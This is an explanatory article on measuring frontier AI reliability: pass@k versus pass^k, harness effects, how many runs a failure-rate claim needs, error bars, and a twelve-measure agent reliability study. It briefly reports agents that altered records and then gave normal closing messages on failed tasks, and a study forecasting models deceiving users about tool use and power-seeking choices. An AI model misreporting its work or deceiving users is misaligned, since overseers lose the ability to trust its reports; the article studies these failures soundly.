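# Why the reliability of frontier AI models across tasks is hard to evaluate

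## What reliability means and why one score does not show it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers and outside researchers compare frontier models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single score, the percentage of tasks on which the model succeeded. Reliability is how dependably a model does what it can do over repeated attempts, changed wording and different tasks. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in reliability.

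Suppose two hypothetical models both score 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The steady model solves the same 60 tasks every time and never solves the other 40. The erratic model has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt. A single pass through the benchmark would not distinguish them. If each model attempts every task three times, the steady model succeeds on all three attempts for 60 tasks, while the erratic model does so for about 22 (0.6³ = 0.216). The steady model also succeeds at least once on 60 tasks, but the erratic model does so on about 94, because it must fail three times in a row to miss a task completely (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936).

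Which of the two models is better depends on the user. A programmer with good automatic tests to identify a working answer should prefer the erratic model and run it three times. Someone who has to act on the first answer is better off with the steady model, at least after finding out which 40 tasks not to give it.

### The measures

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Let *p* be a model's success rate on one particular task over many runs. Three measures follow, each an average over the tasks in the benchmark:

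- pass@1 = average of *p*: the share of single runs that succeed
- pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)^k: the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = average of *p*^k: the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where they can run tests to find a working program among several candidates. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are models that use tools to work through a job in many steps. It added pass^k because a customer gets one attempt rather than the best of eight.

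To calculate pass^k, you raise the model's success rate on each task to the power k and then average across tasks. Raising the headline score to the power k instead gives the wrong answer unless every task is equally hard for the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs, and so succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time. By ten runs, its pass@k is close to 100% and its pass^k is close to zero. This is right for an erratic model, but a steady model's pass@k and pass^k stay the same however many runs there are. A model with a score of *m* can have a pass^k anywhere from *m*^k to *m*, and the two invented models are at the two ends of that range.

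All of this assumes that runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that in practice they often are not, which makes the simple power formula inaccurate. When failures cluster, as can happen when a slow server spoils several runs at once, the formula underestimates pass^k.

Real models fall between the extremes, though not all in the same place. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. After each run, software compared the company's records with the records that a correct run should have left behind. Four of the models show the range:

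| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, are within a point of each other on pass@1. But Astra consistently succeeds or consistently fails at most tasks, while Kimi-K3 succeeds at nearly all of them some of the time. Even Kimi-K3 is far from purely erratic, since a purely erratic model with the same pass@1 would have a pass^20 of practically zero.

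The figures in the pass^20 column are slightly high because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs about a third of a point. Yao and colleagues proposed an unbiased estimate, which for 20 runs is the share of tasks that succeeded every time. By that measure, 231 perfect tasks out of 507 is 45.6%, not 46.9%, and the share for Kimi-K3 is 13.4%. The contrast between the models remains under either method.

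The time horizon has the same ambiguity. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from a model that works in one consistent way, or from one that succeeds fully on some runs and fails catastrophically on others.

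### A score belongs to more than the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software through which it reads files, uses tools and takes actions. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that involved reproducing published scientific results from the original code. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9% of them in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, and on 51.3% in a research harness called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 82.1% in another harness, OpenCode, so the quality of CORE-Agent alone does not explain GPT-5.4's lower score.

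Reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers, mattered much less in that test. GPT-5.4 scored 92.3% at low effort and 97.4% at high effort, a difference of two tasks out of 39 that could easily be luck. The computer running the test can also matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A score therefore describes a combination of model, harness, effort setting and machine, and a buyer who changes any of these has a somewhat different system from the one tested.

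### Three gaps

A claim that a model is dependable has to get across three gaps, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The pass^k metric measures the gap from one run to the next. Some authors use "reliability" to mean only this. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, defines reliability as reproducible success on the same task. This gap is the easiest to study, because a researcher only has to pay to run the same benchmark again.

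A model's success rate can also differ between kinds of task. In Li and colleagues' data, Kimi-K3 succeeded on 82% of runs in online retail, the best result of any model there, but on 41% of runs in a bank's internal IT support. More runs on retail tasks would not have revealed this difference. Consistency across repeated runs can also vary by task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis with three runs per task, found that GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on one class of task than on another, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5.

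The last gap, from the test to real use, is the hardest to measure, since a test is useful partly because it leaves things out. Li and colleagues' simulated customers are cooperative by design, and never misremember an order number or change their minds halfway. Real services also break down, and *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested the effect by making calls to outside services fail at random, with error messages or delays, at rates from zero to 60%. Across that range, pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, hardly changed, while pass^3, which requires all three to succeed, fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model in the test, the difference between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Random faults are still only a stand-in for deployment, and they leave out much else, including the behavior of real users.

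### Why engineers separate reliability from average performance

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power worked on this problem long before language models existed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that scores fifteen models on twelve measures, reviews their methods. Flight-critical software has to behave the same way every time, and aircraft certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear analysts list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each.

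An average score is not enough to plan for failures. It gives trivial and fatal failures equal weight, and a designer can't tell from it which failures to expect, so they can't build a specific backup. In the opening example, the owner of the steady model can identify the 40 tasks it fails and route them elsewhere, but the owner of the erratic model has to guard against failure on every task.

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this definition doesn't yet apply to AI agents. It requires an agreed idea of failure, and an agent can reach the right result unsafely. It requires knowing what demands the system will face, and people ask agents for nearly anything. It also requires fixed operating conditions, while the websites and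 software that agents depend on keep changing. For now, researchers have working measures, which provide much weaker assurance than the guarantee behind an aircraft part.

How much reliability is enough depends on whether anyone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be very useful as a coding assistant, because a programmer reads each suggestion before using it and loses only a few minutes to a bad one. If the same agent issues refunds unsupervised, 100 of every 1,000 customers get the wrong outcome. If it carries out ten steps that each depend on the one before, with a 90% chance of success at each step, it finishes without an error about 35% of the time. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the Princeton study, puts the requirement for unattended, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. That range is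 their judgement, not a measurement, but it does show that a good benchmark score can fall far short of the reliability needed for unsupervised work.

Supervisors need to check the work itself, though. Li and colleagues reviewed about 80,000 failed runs and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed something in the company's records and then ended with a normal closing message. A supervisor who read only the closing messages would have accepted most of these runs as complete.

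### Whether reliability comes with capability

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. People disagree about whether reliability follows from it.

On one view, models become more consistent as they become more accurate, so measuring consistency separately is mostly a distraction. A model that always succeeds is always consistent. If a less than perfect model's success rate rises from 90% to 99% on every task, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row (pass^10) rises from 35% to 90%, even if no one tried to improve consistency. Some evidence supports this view. Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each, and the most accurate was also the most consistent, though they stress how small the sample is. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the chance that an agent gets a single step right rises with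 model size across a range of open models. The correlation is modest (0.36, so size accounts for about an eighth of the variation), with diminishing returns, and no model had a perfect per-step success rate on any non-trivial task.

The opposing view is that reliability is a property of its own, which developers have to measure and train for. Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements over 24 months of model releases in which accuracy climbed a great deal, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that a larger model knows more ways to do a task and so varies more between runs. To the argument from perfection they answer that it holds only at the limit, which current models are far from on realistic agent tasks. The table above gives them some support: GPT-5.4 beats the newer GPT-6 Astra by seven points on pass@1 and trails it by sixteen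 on pass^20, so average success and consistency can clearly move apart. (It is awkward for any simple story that the newer model is the steadier one.)

The disagreement is partly about what reliability means. If it means pass^k, it has to rise when success rates rise on every task. The Princeton measures are built so that accuracy can improve without reliability improving. There is also a factual question about how hard the last few failures are to remove. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight line through their own data would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't believe that projection, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Results from models that still fail on a third of their tasks can't settle this question. Settling it would take a very large number of repeated runs on tasks that models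 already almost always get right.

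## How many runs a reliability claim needs

How large that number has to be follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails at a rate *p* and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^n. If that chance is under 5%, a clean series would be a surprise, so a tester who sees one can rule out that failure rate. The highest rate that the tester can't rule out is the 95% upper bound:

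(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use bounds of this kind for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. The approximation is poor when there are very few runs, so the table uses the exact formula.

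| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the data, not an estimate of the actual rate. A model with five clean runs on a task may well be perfect at it, but a model that fails 45% of the time would also produce five clean runs about one time in twenty. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the business tasks from the previous section in all 20 runs, but judging from any one task's runs alone, its failure rate on that task could still be 14%.

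Showing that a model meets the 99.9% to 99.999% requirement for unattended, high-stakes work therefore takes between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. For the aviation standard of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion. Engineers can avoid most of that testing for an ordinary program if they can prove that it works on nearly all inputs and sample only the rest, but frontier models lack such proofs.

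These figures are also minimums, since they assume that no run fails. With a single failure, a claim that the failure rate is under 1% takes about 470 runs instead of 300. A good model can also easily miss the target by bad luck. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure.

After a failure, a developer may be tempted to fix something and start again until a series finishes without one. If the fixes achieve nothing and the true failure rate is still 1%, each series of 299 runs has a 5% chance of having no failures, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one such series. A report that mentions only the last series would be badly misleading.

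*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests and calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. No failures on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, should move the odds by about 14 to 1 towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. The same result moves the odds by a factor of only 1.3 towards a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. At rates that low, one observed failure is stronger evidence than the whole clean result.

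All these bounds concern failure in general, but a developer may worry more about a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that the next session will produce one. Their bound stays valid no matter how often the tester checks it or when testing stops. They tried the method on about 5,000 real coding sessions, in which a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Even with perfect labels, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

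### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, Yao and colleagues' unbiased estimate of pass^k, the chance of *k* successes in a row, is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 3, there are ten groups of three, and four of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate is 40%.

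Raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, as in the business-task results, gives 0.8³, or 51%. This method overestimates on average because the power curve bends upwards, so lucky series raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. For example, a model that succeeds half the time has a 12.5% chance of three successes in a row, but the method's estimates average 20% over many five-run tests.

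The unbiased formula is right on average but can be far off in any one test. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time, the correct pass^3 is 51%. Five runs will give an estimate of 100% about a third of the time, 40% about two-fifths of the time, 10% about a fifth of the time, and zero otherwise. The closest a five-run estimate can get to 51% is 40%. The standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is 36 points with five runs and still 17 with 20.

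Averaging over 100 tasks like this one, with five runs each, reduces the standard deviation to under four points. A benchmark can therefore have a fairly precise pass^3 even though nobody knows which of its tasks are safe to delegate to a model. The formula also requires at least *k* runs per task, so five runs per task can't give an unbiased pass^10, however many tasks there are.

The same problem affects simpler counts of stable tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent set-ups five times on each of 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the set-up, 18% to 46% of tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. This probably understates the instability, since an agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a failure. The researchers also excluded runs spoiled by technical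 faults, such as a crashed test environment. That is sensible for judging the agent, but a customer would experience those failures too.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

An error bar on a benchmark score has to account for two kinds of luck: which tasks happened to be in the test, and how the model happened to do on each attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each,

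variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Because *K* divides only the variance between runs, more runs of the same tasks improve the estimate of the model's success rate on those tasks but don't make the tasks more representative.

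The steady and erratic models from the previous section are the two extremes. Each scores 60% on 100 tasks, with a standard error of 4.9 points after one run per task. Ten runs per task reduce the erratic model's standard error to 1.5 points, but the steady model's stays at 4.9 because its repeated runs add no new information about the average.

Miller works through a case in between, where the model's success rates are spread evenly from zero to 100% across tasks. Two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. In standard errors, this gives:

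| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

One run on each of 400 tasks gives a more precise estimate of a model's average score than 10,000 runs spread over 100 tasks. But one run per task can't show how consistently the model performs on the same task, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose whether to prioritize measuring the average or consistency.

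In response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, want several runs to be a basic requirement. They are right about claims of reliability, although the draft's view is reasonable for average scores.

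Whether the choice of tasks should count as uncertainty depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of a separate publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claude Opus 5's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the business tasks may be an example. Twenty runs per task measure the success rates on those 507 tasks quite well, but the choice of tasks alone gives Opus 5's score a standard error of roughly two points, so a different set of 507 tasks could reverse the order.

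Separating run-to-run variation from question-to-question variation can also show what sort of unreliability a model has. NIST fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about reading simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were less consistent from run to run on the fallacy questions, while their performance varied more from question to question on the table questions. NIST's method requires extra assumptions about the data, although testers can check some of them.

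Miller advises against trying to remove the variation between runs by turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. On a true-or-false question, a model that gave the right answer 60% of the time at normal temperature would give it every time at zero temperature, and one that gave it 40% of the time would never give it. In Miller's example this triples the variance between questions, and in another it also changes the average score.

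### Related questions and paired comparisons

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that each question is an independent draw. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about the same text, or translations of one question into many languages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and the term is positive when the model tends to get both right or both wrong.

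The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. With Anthropic's models, its corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one, so the test gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, but grew by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

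Repeated runs of the same task are correlated, so they provide less evidence about new tasks than runs of different tasks. If a model passes each of 60 tasks five times, those 300 successful runs don't support a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time on new tasks. If the model either always passes a task or always fails it, there are only 60 observations, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5%.

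Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one if both attempt the same questions. A tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and average the results. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the comparison falls by twice the covariance between the two models' success rates.

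Even so, detecting small differences takes many questions. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, assuming no variation between runs. (An error in the variance makes this figure somewhat too high. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, about 730 questions would be enough.) On a test of 198 questions, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 13 points with one run of each question and about 7 points with ten. More runs could reduce it only to just under 6 points. Many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are smaller than that.

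### The mix of tasks

A narrow error bar on a test score does not help much if people use the model for a different mix of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of easy tasks and 59% of hard ones. On a test with nine easy tasks for every hard one, it scores 95% (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59). At a company whose work is half easy and half hard, it will succeed 79% of the time, so failures will be about four times as common as on the test. Extra runs of the original test would not reveal this gap, because they would only measure the 95% more precisely.

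A tester who knows the mix of tasks in both the test and the company's work can easily correct for the difference by weighting failures. Hard tasks make up 10% of the test and 50% of the work, so each failure on a hard task counts five times, and each failure on an easy task counts a little over half. Li, Hays and colleagues build this weighting into their bound on unseen failures, which requires that the ratio between the two mixes is known and has an upper limit. If the test left out a kind of task that the company does, the ratio for that task has no upper limit, and weighting can't correct for the omission.

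Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Of 300 clean runs on the 90:10 test, only 30 were on hard tasks, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The 300 runs therefore support a claim that the failure rate is under 1% for 90:10 use, but only under about 5% for 50:50 use. A tester who expects hard tasks to matter should include more of them from the start. But nobody knows the mix for a new product yet, and users may change what they ask for once they find out what the model can do.

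### When failures come together

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but runs in deployment may not be, because every user has a copy of the same system. If the model misreads a certain date format, it will misread it for everyone who uses that format, and a fault introduced by an update will reach every user at once.

Two imaginary services each have 1,000 customers a day and an average failure rate of 1%. In the first, failures are independent, so about ten customers have a problem on a typical day. In the second, everything works for 99 days and all 1,000 customers have a problem on the hundredth. A tester who made 300 runs on the second service in one afternoon would probably see no failures and conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time. But the fault affects every run on the day it occurs, so those 300 runs provide only one observation of whether it occurs.

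Shared faults also weaken the usual remedy of adding a second system to check the first. Suppose a worker and a checker have each passed 300 clean tests, so that each has a failure rate of under 1%. If their failures were independent, both would fail together less than once in 10,000 cases. But independence is doubtful when, for example, both are copies of one model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that doesn't assume independence. It divides the same 3 by the total number of tests on all the components that must fail together for the system to fail. Here that total is 600, so the bound is 0.5%, which is 50 times the bound under independence.

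The arithmetic shows that a count of runs means little unless we know what varied between them. It can't show how often shared failures occur in real deployments.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Testing directly for rare failures takes many runs, so some researchers try to extrapolate from smaller tests. A model picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that produced a refusal may also have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, *p*, for each prompt in a small test set, then forecast the highest *p* in a much larger set.

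To make the forecast, the researchers give each prompt a score of −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extend the line to rarer prompts, so a test with 1,000 prompts gives a forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It holds if the top scores follow a common pattern called the Gumbel distribution.

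Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on prompts asking for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, 72% did, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A developer can use forecasts this rough to see that failures are likely at scale, but not to certify a failure rate of 0.1%.

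The forecast also requires the test prompts to come from the same population as later ones, but real attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses. The line is determined by only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a different forecast, and a failure that appears only further out in the tail won't affect the forecast at all. Jones and colleagues could check extrapolations only up to a factor of about 1,000, while popular models handle billions of queries.

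The saving in runs is also smaller than it first seems. In most of the experiments, the researchers could directly calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they counted any useful answer, they had to sample each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, or 500 times for some substances. An agent that works through dozens of steps would probably need repeated runs too, because it has no single answer whose probability a tester could calculate. The experiments dealt with dangerous instructions and power-seeking choices, not ordinary errors such as refunding the wrong customer.

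A more recent approach tries to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools, and compared the forecasts with real ChatGPT traffic after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. That is much closer than the extrapolations from small prompt sets, but those extrapolations were for the single worst prompt rather than the average rate of each behavior. The same kind of automated grader labelled both the simulated and the real conversations, so any type of misbehavior it misses would be absent from both sets of labels, and the forecast would still look accurate.

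## Twelve measures of reliability on fifteen models

A failure rate leaves out much that a user needs to know, such as how much damage a failure does and whether the agent gave any warning. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tries to measure these things too, and divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when the wording, data format or tools change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which the study defines narrowly, is how often the agent breaks rules while working and how badly.

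The twelve measures all run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that differ between two runs |
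| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with faulty tools ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompts | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
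| | Discrimination (AUROC) | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | share of runs with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity in the runs that broke a rule |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcomes, actions and resources count equally toward consistency. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because that score already reflects calibration and discrimination.

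Safety stays out of the overall score. Its formula is the classical one for risk:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs and does the worst kind of harm in the other 1% therefore has a safety score of 0.99. Averaging that score with the other dimensions would make the danger even harder to see, so Rabanser and colleagues propose treating safety as a hard limit that good results elsewhere can't offset. Rare disasters are hard to see even in the safety score alone, so anyone using it should also look at the two measures it's based on.

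### The tests

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, many of which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other benchmark is the airline part of *τ-bench*, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

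According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. It then attempted five rewordings of each task, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. In other runs, the test software injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2, or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o was also used as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

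The results are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows five of the 15 models. Google's scores come from the leaderboard's *Provider* page, and GPT-5.5's scores come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the page titled *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | AUROC | Brier | Overall |
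|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
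| **Airline tasks** | | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues found small, uneven gains in reliability over 24 months, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA.

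### Consistency

Every model had only modest outcome consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. If a model has the same success rate on every task, its outcome consistency is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Outcome consistency therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

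The formula also gives a model a perfect consistency score on a task it fails every time. On GAIA, the least accurate model answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly. Low accuracy guarantees much of the weaker model's score, because a model with an average success rate of *m* can't score below (2*m* − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for the weaker model and 0.34 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a model goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, even though few users would consider the change a loss.

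Small numbers of runs push the score upwards. The observed success rate varies by luck, and squaring turns luck in either direction into extra consistency. With *K* runs per task, the expected score is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

| True success rate | Correct score | Expected with 5 runs | Expected with 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
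| 99% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column matters because the dashboard's airline figures fit three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes out of 78, the total for three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would total 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, its outcome consistency of 0.829 (before rounding to two places) means that 21 tasks had the same result every time and five had mixed results. Removing the bias lowers the consistency score to about 0.74.

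Early versions of the study had a worse problem. The original formula, given on Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page, divided one estimate of the variance between runs by another. Unless all the runs agreed, the ratio was *K*/(*K* − 1), or 1.25 for five runs. Subtracting that from 1 gave a negative number, which the software replaced with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. Explaining the correction, the team says it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate an agent's long-run behavior. That is a reasonable aim for a description, but a buyer wants to know what the agent will do next. Dividing the unbiased variance by its maximum possible value, 0.25, would have given a score without the upward bias.

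The finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones should be treated with some caution. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash matches or beats 2.5 Pro on outcome consistency, and 3.5 Flash beats 3.1 Pro. But the differences on GAIA are at most 0.01, and in each comparison on the airline tasks, the larger model had mixed results on only two more tasks than the smaller one. The settings may also have favored smaller models. The team set the temperature to zero wherever it could, which leaves only small variations from rounding and server load. Reasoning models, which include many of the largest ones in the study, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran at their default settings.

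Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that testing at zero temperature may overstate the reliability available in practice, because models are sometimes most accurate at a higher temperature. Miller warns that using zero temperature can also change what the test measures.

The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order, and the other models show the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap comes from the measures themselves, since two runs with the same order of actions must also have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. A varied order makes an agent harder to audit. Variety may be welcome in brainstorming or open-ended exploration, though, and the team suggests leaving these measures out there.

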